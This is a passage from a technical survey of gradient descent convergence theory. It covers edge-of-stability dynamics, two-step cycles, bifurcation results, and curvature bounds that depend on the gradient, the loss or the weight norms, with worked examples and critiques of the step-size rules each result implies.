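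Edge Flow predicts the timing and height of individual spikes less accurately. With K = 8, the sharpness still stabilised but the loss spikes nearly disappeared, and K = 1 matched the frequency of the swings better. Marion concludes that the spikes come from steps that are too coarse for a sharp turn in the path, rather than from self-stabilisation itself. In the small network, gradient descent and the K = 1 version both diverged at η = 0.4, while the K = 4 version diverged only at about η = 0.5. Starting with a larger oscillation also reduced the overshoot and the spike, because the feedback took effect sooner.

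The comparisons support both models as descriptions of training, but neither model gives a convergence guarantee. Marion has not yet bounded the distance between Edge Flow and gradient descent or proved that the feedback always stabilises the sharpness.

### Small models that settle into a cycle

Chen and Bruna prove how gradient descent behaves in some models when the step size is too large for any minimum to be stable. They study two gradient steps at a time. A point that returns to itself after two steps belongs to a cycle, in which gradient descent alternates between two points forever.

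For a function f of one variable with a minimum where f″ > 0 and f‴ is not zero, such cycles exist at step sizes just above 2/f″ if

3(f‴)² − f″f⁗ > 0

at the minimum. A negative fourth derivative helps because the curvature then falls on both sides. A large third derivative of either sign also helps, because it moves the centre of the oscillation towards the flatter side.

Gradient descent on ½(uv − 1)² provably converges to a cycle when the step size η satisfies 1 < η < 1.121 and both weights stay positive. The weights also become equal, however unbalanced they were at the start. At η = 1.1, both weights eventually alternate between about 0.815 and 1.116, and the loss between 0.057 and 0.030. To reach a minimum, we would have to reduce the step size.

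Chen and Bruna extend this to a student network with one ReLU neuron and a trained output weight, which learns to match a teacher neuron of length 1. The loss is an average over inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The student's weights start small and balanced between the layers, with its neuron at most 90 degrees from the teacher. For step sizes above d and up to 1.1d, the neuron turns to the teacher's direction while its length and the output weight settle into the same kind of cycle.

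For products of matrices, Chen and Bruna observed similar cycles but did not prove convergence. Let σ be the largest eigenvalue of the target matrix. In one set of experiments, gradient descent alternated between two points when ησ was between 1 and 1.23, and cycled through four points when ησ was between 1.23 and 1.28. Above 1.28, it became chaotic.

### Modified gradient descent near a set of minima

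Arora and colleagues prove a result for much more general losses, but for two modified forms of gradient descent. One is normalised gradient descent, in which every step has length η, and the other is ordinary gradient descent on √L instead of L. Both keep oscillating near a minimum however small η is, because the normalised steps do not shrink as they approach it, and √L usually has a kink where the loss is zero, as √(x²) = |x| does at x = 0.

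The theorem requires that L have four continuous derivatives and that its zero-loss points form a smooth surface. The Hessian must have the same rank everywhere on this surface and a unique largest eigenvalue at each point. The theorem describes the limit as η goes to zero. It also requires the oscillation along the top eigenvector to be large enough at some early moment, and an occasional random perturbation of size about η¹⁰⁰.

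Training then has two phases. The first takes on the order of 1/η steps, during which the weights follow gradient flow to within a distance of order η from the surface. The second takes on the order of 1/η² steps, during which the weights jump back and forth across the surface along the top eigenvector while drifting along the surface in the direction that lowers the sharpness.

For normalised gradient descent, √L averaged over two consecutive steps is about ½η√(S/2), where S is the sharpness. This average therefore falls as the sharpness falls, even though the loss can rise at individual steps. The proof shows how oscillation can lead to flatter minima in high dimensions, but it does not cover ordinary gradient descent on L with a fixed step size.

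### Logistic regression with any step size

For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges at any fixed step size, however large. Wu, Braverman and Lee studied this setting in 2023, as did Wu, Bartlett and colleagues in 2024. We can prove a version of the result by comparing the weights with a reference point, as in the proofs for classification losses.

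Suppose every input has length at most 1 and a unit vector v separates the classes with margin γ, so yᵢxᵢ·v ≥ γ for every example. Gradient descent starts at w = 0, and the reference point is av, with a = (log T + η/2)/γ. Each step changes the squared distance to av by −2η∇L·(w(t) − av) + η²‖∇L‖².

For large η, the last term is the dangerous one. Let p be the average of |ℓ′| over the examples. Since p is at most 1 and ‖∇L‖ is at most p, the last term is at most η²p. The slope of the loss along v is at most −γp, so the η/2 in the reference point contributes at most −η²p and cancels it. Convexity handles the rest, and summing over T steps gives

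average loss ≤ 1/T + (log T + η/2)²/(2γ²ηT).

For example, take γ = 0.5 and η = 20. The sharpness here is never above ¼, so the descent lemma covers step sizes below 8 from any starting point, but not 20. The loss averaged over the first 260 steps is at most 0.097, so it has been below 0.1 at least once. The sharpness is at most the loss, so at that step it is below 2/η = 0.1. From then on, the descent lemma applies and the loss falls at every step.

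Gan likewise argues that instability is temporary in this setting because the minimum is at infinity, where the sharpness vanishes, so training eventually leaves the edge of stability. The proof requires convexity, which deep networks lack, but Gan also cites a 2024 analysis of two-layer networks in which a stable phase follows an unstable one.

### Product-stability and bifurcations

The cycles in Chen and Bruna's models last forever because every minimum is too sharp. If flatter minima exist nearby, the oscillation can carry the weights to one of them. Gan proves this for losses of the form l(uv), where l is a function of one variable with a minimum at z*. The proof assumes that l satisfies a condition Gan calls product-stability, which is the same inequality that Chen and Bruna used for cycles.

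In this model, z = uv approximately follows gradient descent on l with step size η(u² + v²). If the sharpness starts slightly above 2/η, z moves away from z* and approaches a two-step cycle. On the cycle, l′ has opposite signs at consecutive steps, so two steps multiply u² + v² by about 1 − 2η²|l′(zₜ)l′(zₜ₊₁)|. As u² + v² slowly shrinks, so does the cycle. Once the sharpness is just below 2/η, the weights converge to a minimum.

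The theorem requires a small enough η, a starting product close to z* and a starting sharpness only slightly above 2/η. If the sharpness also starts at least a fixed small fraction above the threshold, Gan predicts its final value as

2/η − 3l″(z*)⁴η/A,

up to smaller terms, where A = 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ at z*. For binary cross-entropy with a target probability of ½, l″ is ¼ and A is 1/32. With η = 0.01, the final sharpness is then about 199.996.

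Binary cross-entropy is product-stable for every target probability, but its minimum is at a finite point only if the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The squared loss has A = 0, so the theorem does not cover ½(uv − 1)², though it does cover deeper versions such as (u²v² − 1)². Gan also measured a version of A for many weights in a tanh network trained on 5,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. This quantity was large and positive while the sharpness oscillated around 2/η.

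Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extends the argument to losses with any number of weights. The loss must have four continuous derivatives and a smooth surface of minima. At each minimum, the Hessian must have a unique largest eigenvalue and positive curvature in every direction away from the surface. Let q be the top eigenvector and H† the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts it in the curved directions. The condition that replaces product-stability is

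3gᵀH†g − ∇⁴L(q, q, q, q) > 0, with g = ∇³L(q, q).

If this holds at a minimum, and the sharpness there changes to first order along the surface, then gradient descent with a step size of exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at that minimum converges to a minimum from every starting point in some neighbourhood. The weights oscillate across the surface and drift along it towards lower sharpness, as in Arora and colleagues' result, but here the method is ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size.

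Of these results, this theorem comes closest to describing deep networks, because it does not restrict the architecture. However, it requires a starting point already near a minimum, and the size of the neighbourhood is unknown. The known evidence that trained networks satisfy the inequality is empirical.

| Result | Loss or model | Step size | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damian and colleagues | smooth, one unstable direction, progressive sharpening assumed | 2/η equals the sharpness on the constrained path | stays near the constrained path for about 1/ε steps |
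| Chen and Bruna | ½(uv − 1)², positive weights | 1 < η < 1.121 | two-step cycle |
| Chen and Bruna | one ReLU neuron, inputs on a sphere | d < η ≤ 1.1d | correct direction, two-step cycle |
| Arora and colleagues | smooth surface of minima, modified gradient descent | η → 0 | drifts to flatter minima |
| Logistic regression | linear classifier, separable data | any fixed η | loss tends to zero |
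| Gan, product-stability | l(uv), starting near a minimum | small η, starting sharpness just above 2/η | converges to a minimum |
| Gan, bifurcation | smooth surface of minima, starting near it | 2 divided by the sharpness at a nearby minimum | converges to a minimum |

### Does the edge coupling explain the threshold?

Most of these results start with the sharpness already near 2/η. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, aims to explain why training gets there from an arbitrary starting point. Litman defines a function of two weight vectors, the edge coupling:

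L(v) + L(w) − ‖v − w‖²/(2η).

The coupling's gradient with respect to v is zero exactly when w is one gradient step from v, so that w = v − η∇L(v). The gradients with respect to v and w are both zero only at stationary points of the loss and at two-step cycles. If v and w start at the same minimum and move apart along a direction d, the coupling curves upwards when the curvature of the loss along d is above 2/η and downwards when it is below. Therefore 2/η is the curvature at which two-step cycles can first branch off from a minimum.

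The claim about training rests on the loss identity summed over many steps, the same arithmetic that keeps the measured curvature along the steps close to 2/η. If dₜ is step t and kₜ is the average curvature along it, the sum over T steps is

Σ‖dₜ‖²(2/η − kₜ) = 2[L(w(0)) − L(w(T))].

The right-hand side is at most twice the initial loss, so if the sum of the squared step lengths is large, the average of kₜ, weighted by ‖dₜ‖², cannot be far below 2/η. If the loss also stays bounded, this average tends to 2/η as the sum grows without limit. Litman confirmed this in runs of 4,000 steps at four step sizes.

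The theorem is correct, but Litman's description of 2/η as a "global attractor" overstates the result. The identity also holds for L(w) = ½w² with η = 0.1, where the curvature is always 1 and never moves towards the threshold of 20. Starting from w = 1, the squared step lengths add up to only 0.053, and the weighted average is 20 − 19 = 1. The theorem implies that either the squared step lengths have a finite sum, or the curvature along some steps comes arbitrarily close to 2/η or exceeds it. It does not determine which happens for a given network.

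If the curvature along the steps stays below 2/η by a fixed amount, the sum is finite, so assuming an infinite sum rules out this ordinary kind of lasting stability. Litman acknowledges that the theorem does not predict how long training stays at the edge of stability or how the loss falls there.

### What a theorem for deep networks would need

None of these accounts explains progressive sharpening in general deep networks. Damian and colleagues assume it, and in Edge Flow it comes from the gradient of the loss. Gan's bifurcation paper describes it as unresolved. There are partial results for simpler models, including a 2022 proof, cited by Damian and colleagues, for a two-layer network.

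A convergence theorem would have to start from random weights and show either that the sharpness stays below 2/η or that self-stabilisation occurs when the sharpness exceeds it. The second case would require controlling the dynamics over many cycles, often with several unstable directions. When the largest eigenvalue is not unique, the sharpness may not be differentiable, so the derivation from ∇S does not apply unchanged.

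Even if gradient descent always follows the constrained path, the loss may not reach zero. The path could stop at a point where every direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness above 2/η. With the squared loss, the sharpness at a zero-loss solution is ‖J‖², so the constraint allows such a solution only if ‖J‖² is at most 2/η. A proof that the loss reaches zero would have to show that a solution meeting this bound exists and that the path leads to it.

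The wide-network proofs use the PL* condition to rule out points where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. They usually obtain this condition by showing that the tangent kernel stays almost constant. The sharpness then stays almost constant too, so a step size that is safe at the start remains safe. At the edge of stability the kernel usually changes a lot, so a proof would need a lower bound on the gradient that holds despite this change.

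## Smoothness bounds that depend on the weights or the gradient

The proofs for wide networks rely on the weights staying in a region where a single smoothness constant β holds. To cover networks of ordinary width, several researchers replace β with a bound that varies from point to point, and take shorter steps where the bound is large. The bound can depend on the gradient, the loss, the path of the step or the size of the weights. The bound must hold along the whole step, so a proof must also limit how much it can grow between the old weights and the new ones.

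### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, allow the curvature to grow in proportion to the gradient:

‖∇²L(w)‖ ≤ b₀ + b₁‖∇L(w)‖.

They call this condition (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, where L₀ and L₁ are the constants b₀ and b₁. Ordinary smoothness is the case b₁ = 0. Every polynomial in one variable satisfies the condition, although polynomials of degree three or more are not smooth in the ordinary sense.

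The condition limits how fast the curvature can rise during a step. Per unit of distance, the gradient norm changes by at most the Hessian norm, so b₀ + b₁‖∇L‖ grows by a factor of at most e^(b₁s) over a distance s. Suppose we choose the step size

η = 1 / (2(b₀ + b₁‖∇L(w)‖)).

The step is then shorter than 1/(2b₁), so the curvature along it is at most √e (b₀ + b₁‖∇L(w)‖), where √e ≈ 1.65. With this bound as β, the descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls by at least (η/2)‖∇L(w)‖².

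This step size is close to the constant 1/(2b₀) when the gradient is small, and the length of the step levels off near 1/(2b₁) when the gradient is large. Gradient clipping, a common technique for training language models, does nearly the same thing by using a fixed step size but shortening any step that exceeds a set length.

For example, the loss cosh(w) − 1 has curvature cosh(w), which is at most 1 + |sinh(w)|, so it satisfies the condition with b₀ = b₁ = 1. At w = 10, the curvature is about 11,000. A fixed step size of 1/11,000 is safe when starting there, but the curvature near the minimum is only about 1, so gradient descent needs about 58,000 steps to come within 0.01 of the minimum, compared with 29 using the step size above.

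Zhang and colleagues prove that clipping has this advantage in general. To reach a gradient norm of ε, clipped gradient descent needs on the order of b₀/ε² steps, plus a number that does not depend on ε. Gradient descent with a fixed step size needs on the order of (b₀ + b₁G)/ε² steps in the worst case, up to a factor of log G, where G is the largest gradient norm at any weights where the loss is no higher than at the start. Clipping therefore helps most when G is large, as it is when the gradient is large at the start of training.

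The condition came from measurements by Zhang and colleagues, who trained AWD-LSTM, a recurrent language model, on the Penn Treebank dataset and found that the local curvature rose with the gradient norm. The correlation was much weaker at a learning rate of 2 than at the usual 30. When they trained the image classifier ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, they found no such correlation, but it appeared with clipping and a learning rate of 5. They suggest that clipping lets training pass through sharply curved regions that it would otherwise have to avoid by using a small learning rate. The correlation therefore depends partly on the training method, and measurements along a few training runs cannot establish that the inequality holds everywhere the proof needs it.

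### Networks that violate the condition

The two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² is not (L₀, L₁)-smooth. Along the curve uv = 1, the gradient is zero but the sharpness, u² + v², is unbounded, so no constant b₀ can bound it. For the same reason, the loss violates every bound that depends only on the gradient norm, including a 2023 generalisation that replaces b₀ + b₁‖∇L‖ with any non-decreasing function of ‖∇L‖.

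In linear networks, the gradient and the Hessian contain many of the same products of weight matrices, which Zhang and colleagues give as an informal reason to expect the condition. But the gradient Jᵀr also contains the residuals r, while the Gauss–Newton term JᵀJ does not. So when the training error is small, the gradient can be tiny even though the curvature is large.

If u and v stay equal, the two-weight loss satisfies the condition with b₀ = 2 and b₁ = 3/√2, because large equal weights also produce a large residual. Known results for networks have similar restrictions. Mu and Klabjan list three cases in which researchers have proved that the gradient or the loss bounds the curvature: deep linear networks whose layers stay balanced, two-layer networks with one layer fixed, and two-layer networks with a strictly increasing activation and linearly separable data.

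Even where the condition holds, b₀ and b₁ are usually unknown. *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth Problems* (2026) presents a method that keeps a region of candidate (b₀, b₁) pairs and discards those that an unsuccessful step rules out.

### Curvature bounded by the loss

The loss can take the place of the gradient norm:

‖∇²L(w)‖ ≤ b₀ + b₁L(w).

The logistic loss satisfies this with b₀ = 0 when the output gradients stay bounded. For any loss with this property, the argument used for the tanh network shows that every step size below 2/(b₀ + b₁L(w)) lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero.

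This bound also fails on the curve uv = 1, because the loss there is zero. Adding a penalty on large weights, (c/2)(u² + v²), to the two-weight loss makes the bound hold with b₁ = 2/c + 1, because u² + v² is then at most 2/c times the penalised loss. But at c = 0.001, b₁ is 2,001, so the step size can be only about 0.001 when the penalised loss is 1. The penalty also moves the minimum away from weights that fit the data exactly.

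### Curvature along the step only

Mishkin, Khaled and colleagues (2024), in *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods*, measure the curvature only between the old weights and the new ones. They call a function M(w, w′) a directional smoothness function if

L(w′) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w)·(w′ − w) + ½M(w, w′)‖w′ − w‖²

for all w and w′. One choice that works without convexity is the highest average curvature over any initial part of the step. The smallest possible choice is the absolute value of k, the average curvature that determines exactly when a step raises the loss.

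A gradient step lowers the loss if η is below 2/M. Since M depends on where the step ends, and therefore on η, we have to solve an equation to find a suitable step size. Mishkin and colleagues study steps with η = 1/M. When M equals k, such a step lowers the loss by exactly half of the first-order estimate.

For the two-weight loss at u = v = 10, the solution is η ≈ 0.0046, and one step lowers the loss from about 4,900 to 419. A step size of 0.0033, the reciprocal of the sharpness at the start, lowers the loss only to 957. The longer step is safe because the curvature falls along the step.

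In a network, we could look for such a step by trying several values of η and computing the loss for each. Every step would then lower the loss, but this would not guarantee convergence at any particular rate, because M could keep growing and the steps could shrink towards zero.

The convergence rates that Mishkin and colleagues prove are for convex functions. In that setting, they show that we can avoid solving the equation by using the Polyak step size,

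η = γ(L(w) − L*)/‖∇L(w)‖²,

where L* is the minimum loss and γ is between 1 and 2. Up to a constant factor, it achieves the same guarantee as steps with η = 1/M, for every choice of M. If a network can fit its data exactly, L* is zero and the Polyak step size is easy to compute, but the theorem does not apply because the loss is not convex. Their experiments are also on convex problems. On one logistic regression dataset, their bounds were ten times tighter than the classical ones.

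### A polynomial in the size of the weights

Mu and Klabjan derive a curvature bound from the structure of the network. They consider networks with D weight matrices and one output, and do not divide by √m. The activation must grow at most linearly, and its slope must be bounded and change at a bounded rate. The loss must be a smooth function of the output, as the squared loss and binary cross-entropy are.

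Let z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ be the input to the units of layer l and h⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(z⁽ˡ⁾) their output, with h⁽⁰⁾ = x. Let δ⁽ˡ⁾ be the derivative of the network's output with respect to z⁽ˡ⁾. We can compute it backwards from the last layer:

δ⁽ˡ⁾ = σ′(z⁽ˡ⁾) ⊙ (W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ᵀδ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient of the output with respect to W⁽ˡ⁾ is the matrix δ⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ᵀ.

Each layer multiplies the size of a signal by at most a constant times ‖w‖, and in the forward direction it may also add a constant offset. The size of h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is therefore at most a polynomial of degree l − 1 in ‖w‖, and the size of δ⁽ˡ⁾ is at most a multiple of ‖w‖ᴰ⁻ˡ. The product of these two bounds has degree D − 1 in every layer.

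To bound the curvature, Mu and Klabjan compare these signals at two sets of weights, w and w′. The input to a layer changes both because its own matrix changes and because the signals from the layer below change. If c bounds the slope of the activation and Δ stands for the change from w to w′, then

‖Δz⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ ‖h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖ · ‖w′ − w‖ + c‖w′‖ · ‖Δz⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖.

Only the first term appears in the first layer, because the data do not change. Working up through the layers, we find that Δz⁽ˡ⁾ is at most ‖w′ − w‖ times a polynomial of degree l − 1. δ⁽ˡ⁾ satisfies a similar backward recursion, with an extra term because σ′ changes with z⁽ˡ⁾.

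Together, these bounds imply that the gradient of the loss changes by at most the product of ‖w′ − w‖, (1 + √L(w)) and a polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in ‖w‖ and ‖w′‖. The Gauss–Newton term alone can reach this degree, since it is a product of two output gradients, each of degree D − 1.

### The step size rule and the convergence rate

Integrating this bound along a step d gives a new descent lemma:

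L(w + d) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + C(1 + √L(w)) P(‖w‖) (‖d‖²/2 + ‖d‖³/3 + … + ‖d‖²ᴰ/(2D)),

where P(s) = 1 + s + s² + … + s²ᴰ⁻² and C depends on the depth, the layer sizes, the data, the activation and the loss function. The integration replaces powers of ‖w + d‖ with powers of ‖w‖ and ‖d‖, so we can compute the factor in front of the last bracket before taking the step. The step size therefore has an explicit formula:

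η = 1 / (ρ(1 + √L(w)) P(‖w‖)), with ρ = 2D·C.

This keeps every step shorter than 1, so the higher powers of ‖d‖ are no larger than ‖d‖². The loss then falls by at least (η/(2D))‖∇L(w)‖².

The two-weight loss comes from a network of this kind with D = 2 and ρ = 4,096. The table compares the prescribed step size with the reciprocal of the sharpness.

| u, v | Loss | Gradient norm | Sharpness | 1/sharpness | Prescribed η |
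|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3, 3 | 32 | 34 | 26 | 0.038 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10, 10 | 4,900 | 1,400 | 299 | 0.0033 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.010 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the last row, the gradient and the loss are both zero, but the rule still reflects the high curvature. It is also too conservative, by factors of about 5,000 to 200,000. The excess is largest when the loss is high, because the rule multiplies the effects of large weights and large residuals, while in the Hessian split for this loss they add.

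To obtain a convergence rate, let S be the sum of the step sizes over T steps. The guaranteed decreases add up to at most the initial loss, so the smallest squared gradient norm is at most 2D·L(w(0))/S. We still need to show that S keeps growing, even though the steps shrink as the weights grow. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights move a distance of at most order √S. The next step size is then at least of order 1/Sᴰ⁻¹, and a sum that grows at this rate reaches order T^(1/D) after T steps. Hence

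smallest ‖∇L‖² over T steps = O(1/T^(1/D)).

Mu and Klabjan prove the same rate through a longer induction on the size of the weights. At this rate, reducing the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many steps with two layers and 10,000 times as many with four. If the weights stay bounded, a constant step size gives the usual rate of 1/T, so the same reduction takes ten times as many steps. It is an open question whether deeper networks can avoid the slower rate.

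### The size of the prescribed steps

The constant ρ contains the factor 2²ᴰ⁺³D⁵ and the size of the largest layer, including the input. For D = 4 and CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, with the other constants set to 1,

ρ = 2¹¹ × 4⁵ × 3,072 ≈ 6.4 × 10⁹.

The step size is therefore below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the weights and the loss are. With an initial loss of 0.69, the theorem guarantees a squared gradient norm of 0.01 only after more than 3.5 trillion steps.

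This leaves out the polynomial. Suppose the network has three hidden layers of 512 units, and each weight starts with a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. Then ‖w‖ is about 39 and P(‖w‖) is about 3.7 × 10⁹, so the step size is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. In single-precision arithmetic, such a step would leave almost every weight unchanged.

In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan replace 1/ρ with 0.75‖w(0)‖²ᴰ⁻². They tuned the factor 0.75. For the initial weights in the last example, this replacement makes the step size about 10¹⁹ times larger. The experiments therefore test how the step size should vary with the weights and the loss, but not how large it should be.

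They trained networks with hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy, batches of 512 images and the GELU activation, a smooth alternative to the ReLU. The theorem does not cover minibatches or cross-entropy with more than two classes. At D = 4, training with the adaptive step size was faster and more stable than with constant step sizes of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1, and the results at other depths were similar.

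But the adaptive step size also starts at about 0.3, three to six times the constant step sizes, and falls as the weights grow. The comparison includes no other decreasing schedule, so the advantage may come from starting with a large step size and decreasing it, rather than from the particular polynomial.

In a second experiment, Mu and Klabjan tested the effect of depth. Adding layers normally adds weights, so they built networks whose later layers all reuse part of the first layer's weight matrix. This keeps the number of weights the same at every depth, and the theorem still applies to the architecture. Deeper networks trained more slowly with both constant and adaptive step sizes, and the network with D = 8 was the slowest.

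The exception was the network with D = 2, whose loss fell quickly at first but then levelled off above those of all the deeper networks. When they extended this run from 100 to 1,000 epochs, the weights kept growing even though the loss had nearly stopped changing. They interpret this as the weights converging towards a stationary point at infinity, which a proof that confines the weights to a bounded region could not cover.

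Mu and Klabjan take the slowdown as evidence that the rate really depends on depth. The slowdown is weak evidence for the exponent 1/D because the experiment compares training losses rather than the smallest gradient norms, and because depth also changes which functions the network can represent. The deeper networks also spent longer on a plateau near their initial weights.

### From a small gradient to a small loss

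Mu and Klabjan's theorem applies at any width but guarantees only a small gradient, which can occur even when the loss is high. If every weight in a tanh network starts at zero, all the hidden signals are zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. The theorem's guarantee is therefore met at the first step, whatever the loss is.

In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, Wang adds conditions that rule out such starting points. Wang's smoothness bound is also a polynomial in the weight norms. Sums, products and compositions of functions preserve this kind of bound, so it covers attention, convolution and normalisation layers, and transformers built from them. But Wang does not compute the polynomial's degree. The bound depends on the weights after the step as well as before it, so it does not directly give a step size.

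Wang therefore keeps the weights in a ball of radius R around a stationary point w*. The proof assumes that

∇L(w)·(w − w*) ≥ −q‖∇L(w)‖²

for some constant q, wherever in the ball the gradient norm exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. A gradient step with η ≤ 1 then increases the squared distance to w* by at most η(2q + 1)‖∇L(w)‖². The descent lemma limits the sum of η‖∇L‖² over all steps, and so limits how far the weights can travel.

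Every continuously differentiable loss satisfies this assumption with q = R/ε, so the assumption excludes no network with smooth activations. But this value of q can make the ball very large. With a step size of up to 1/β, an initial loss of 1 and ε = 0.01, R is at least 400. If the smoothness polynomial has degree 6, as in Mu and Klabjan's bound for D = 4, its leading term can reach 4 × 10¹⁵ in this ball, and the permitted step size shrinks accordingly.

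The width condition is more restrictive. The one wide layer near the output must have more than nd units, where d is the dimension of both the inputs and the outputs in Wang's setting. With n = 50,000 examples and d = 3,072, the layer needs about 154 million units. The inputs must also come from a distribution with a probability density, so that exact duplicates have probability zero.

Under these conditions, Wang proves that the tangent kernel is non-singular at every step for almost all initial weights and all but finitely many step sizes, possibly after an arbitrarily small rescaling of the layers. Each step lowers the loss by some fraction while the gradient norm is above ε. But the kernel's smallest eigenvalue could approach zero during training, and these fractions would shrink with it, so the theorem guarantees only that the gradient norm falls to ε.

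Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume fits the data exactly. This does not rule out convergence to a higher loss, because gradient descent can approach a point in that set without entering the set.

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove a stronger result for gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is weak enough, gradient descent enters a neighbourhood of weights that minimise the training loss. They keep the conditions on the width and the data, and also assume that the unpenalised loss has zero gradient when all the weights are zero.

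None of these three theorems covers ReLU networks, because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump, and no polynomial in the size of the weights can bound its rate of change at a jump. All three also use step sizes that make the training objective fall at every step, so they do not describe training at the edge of stability.
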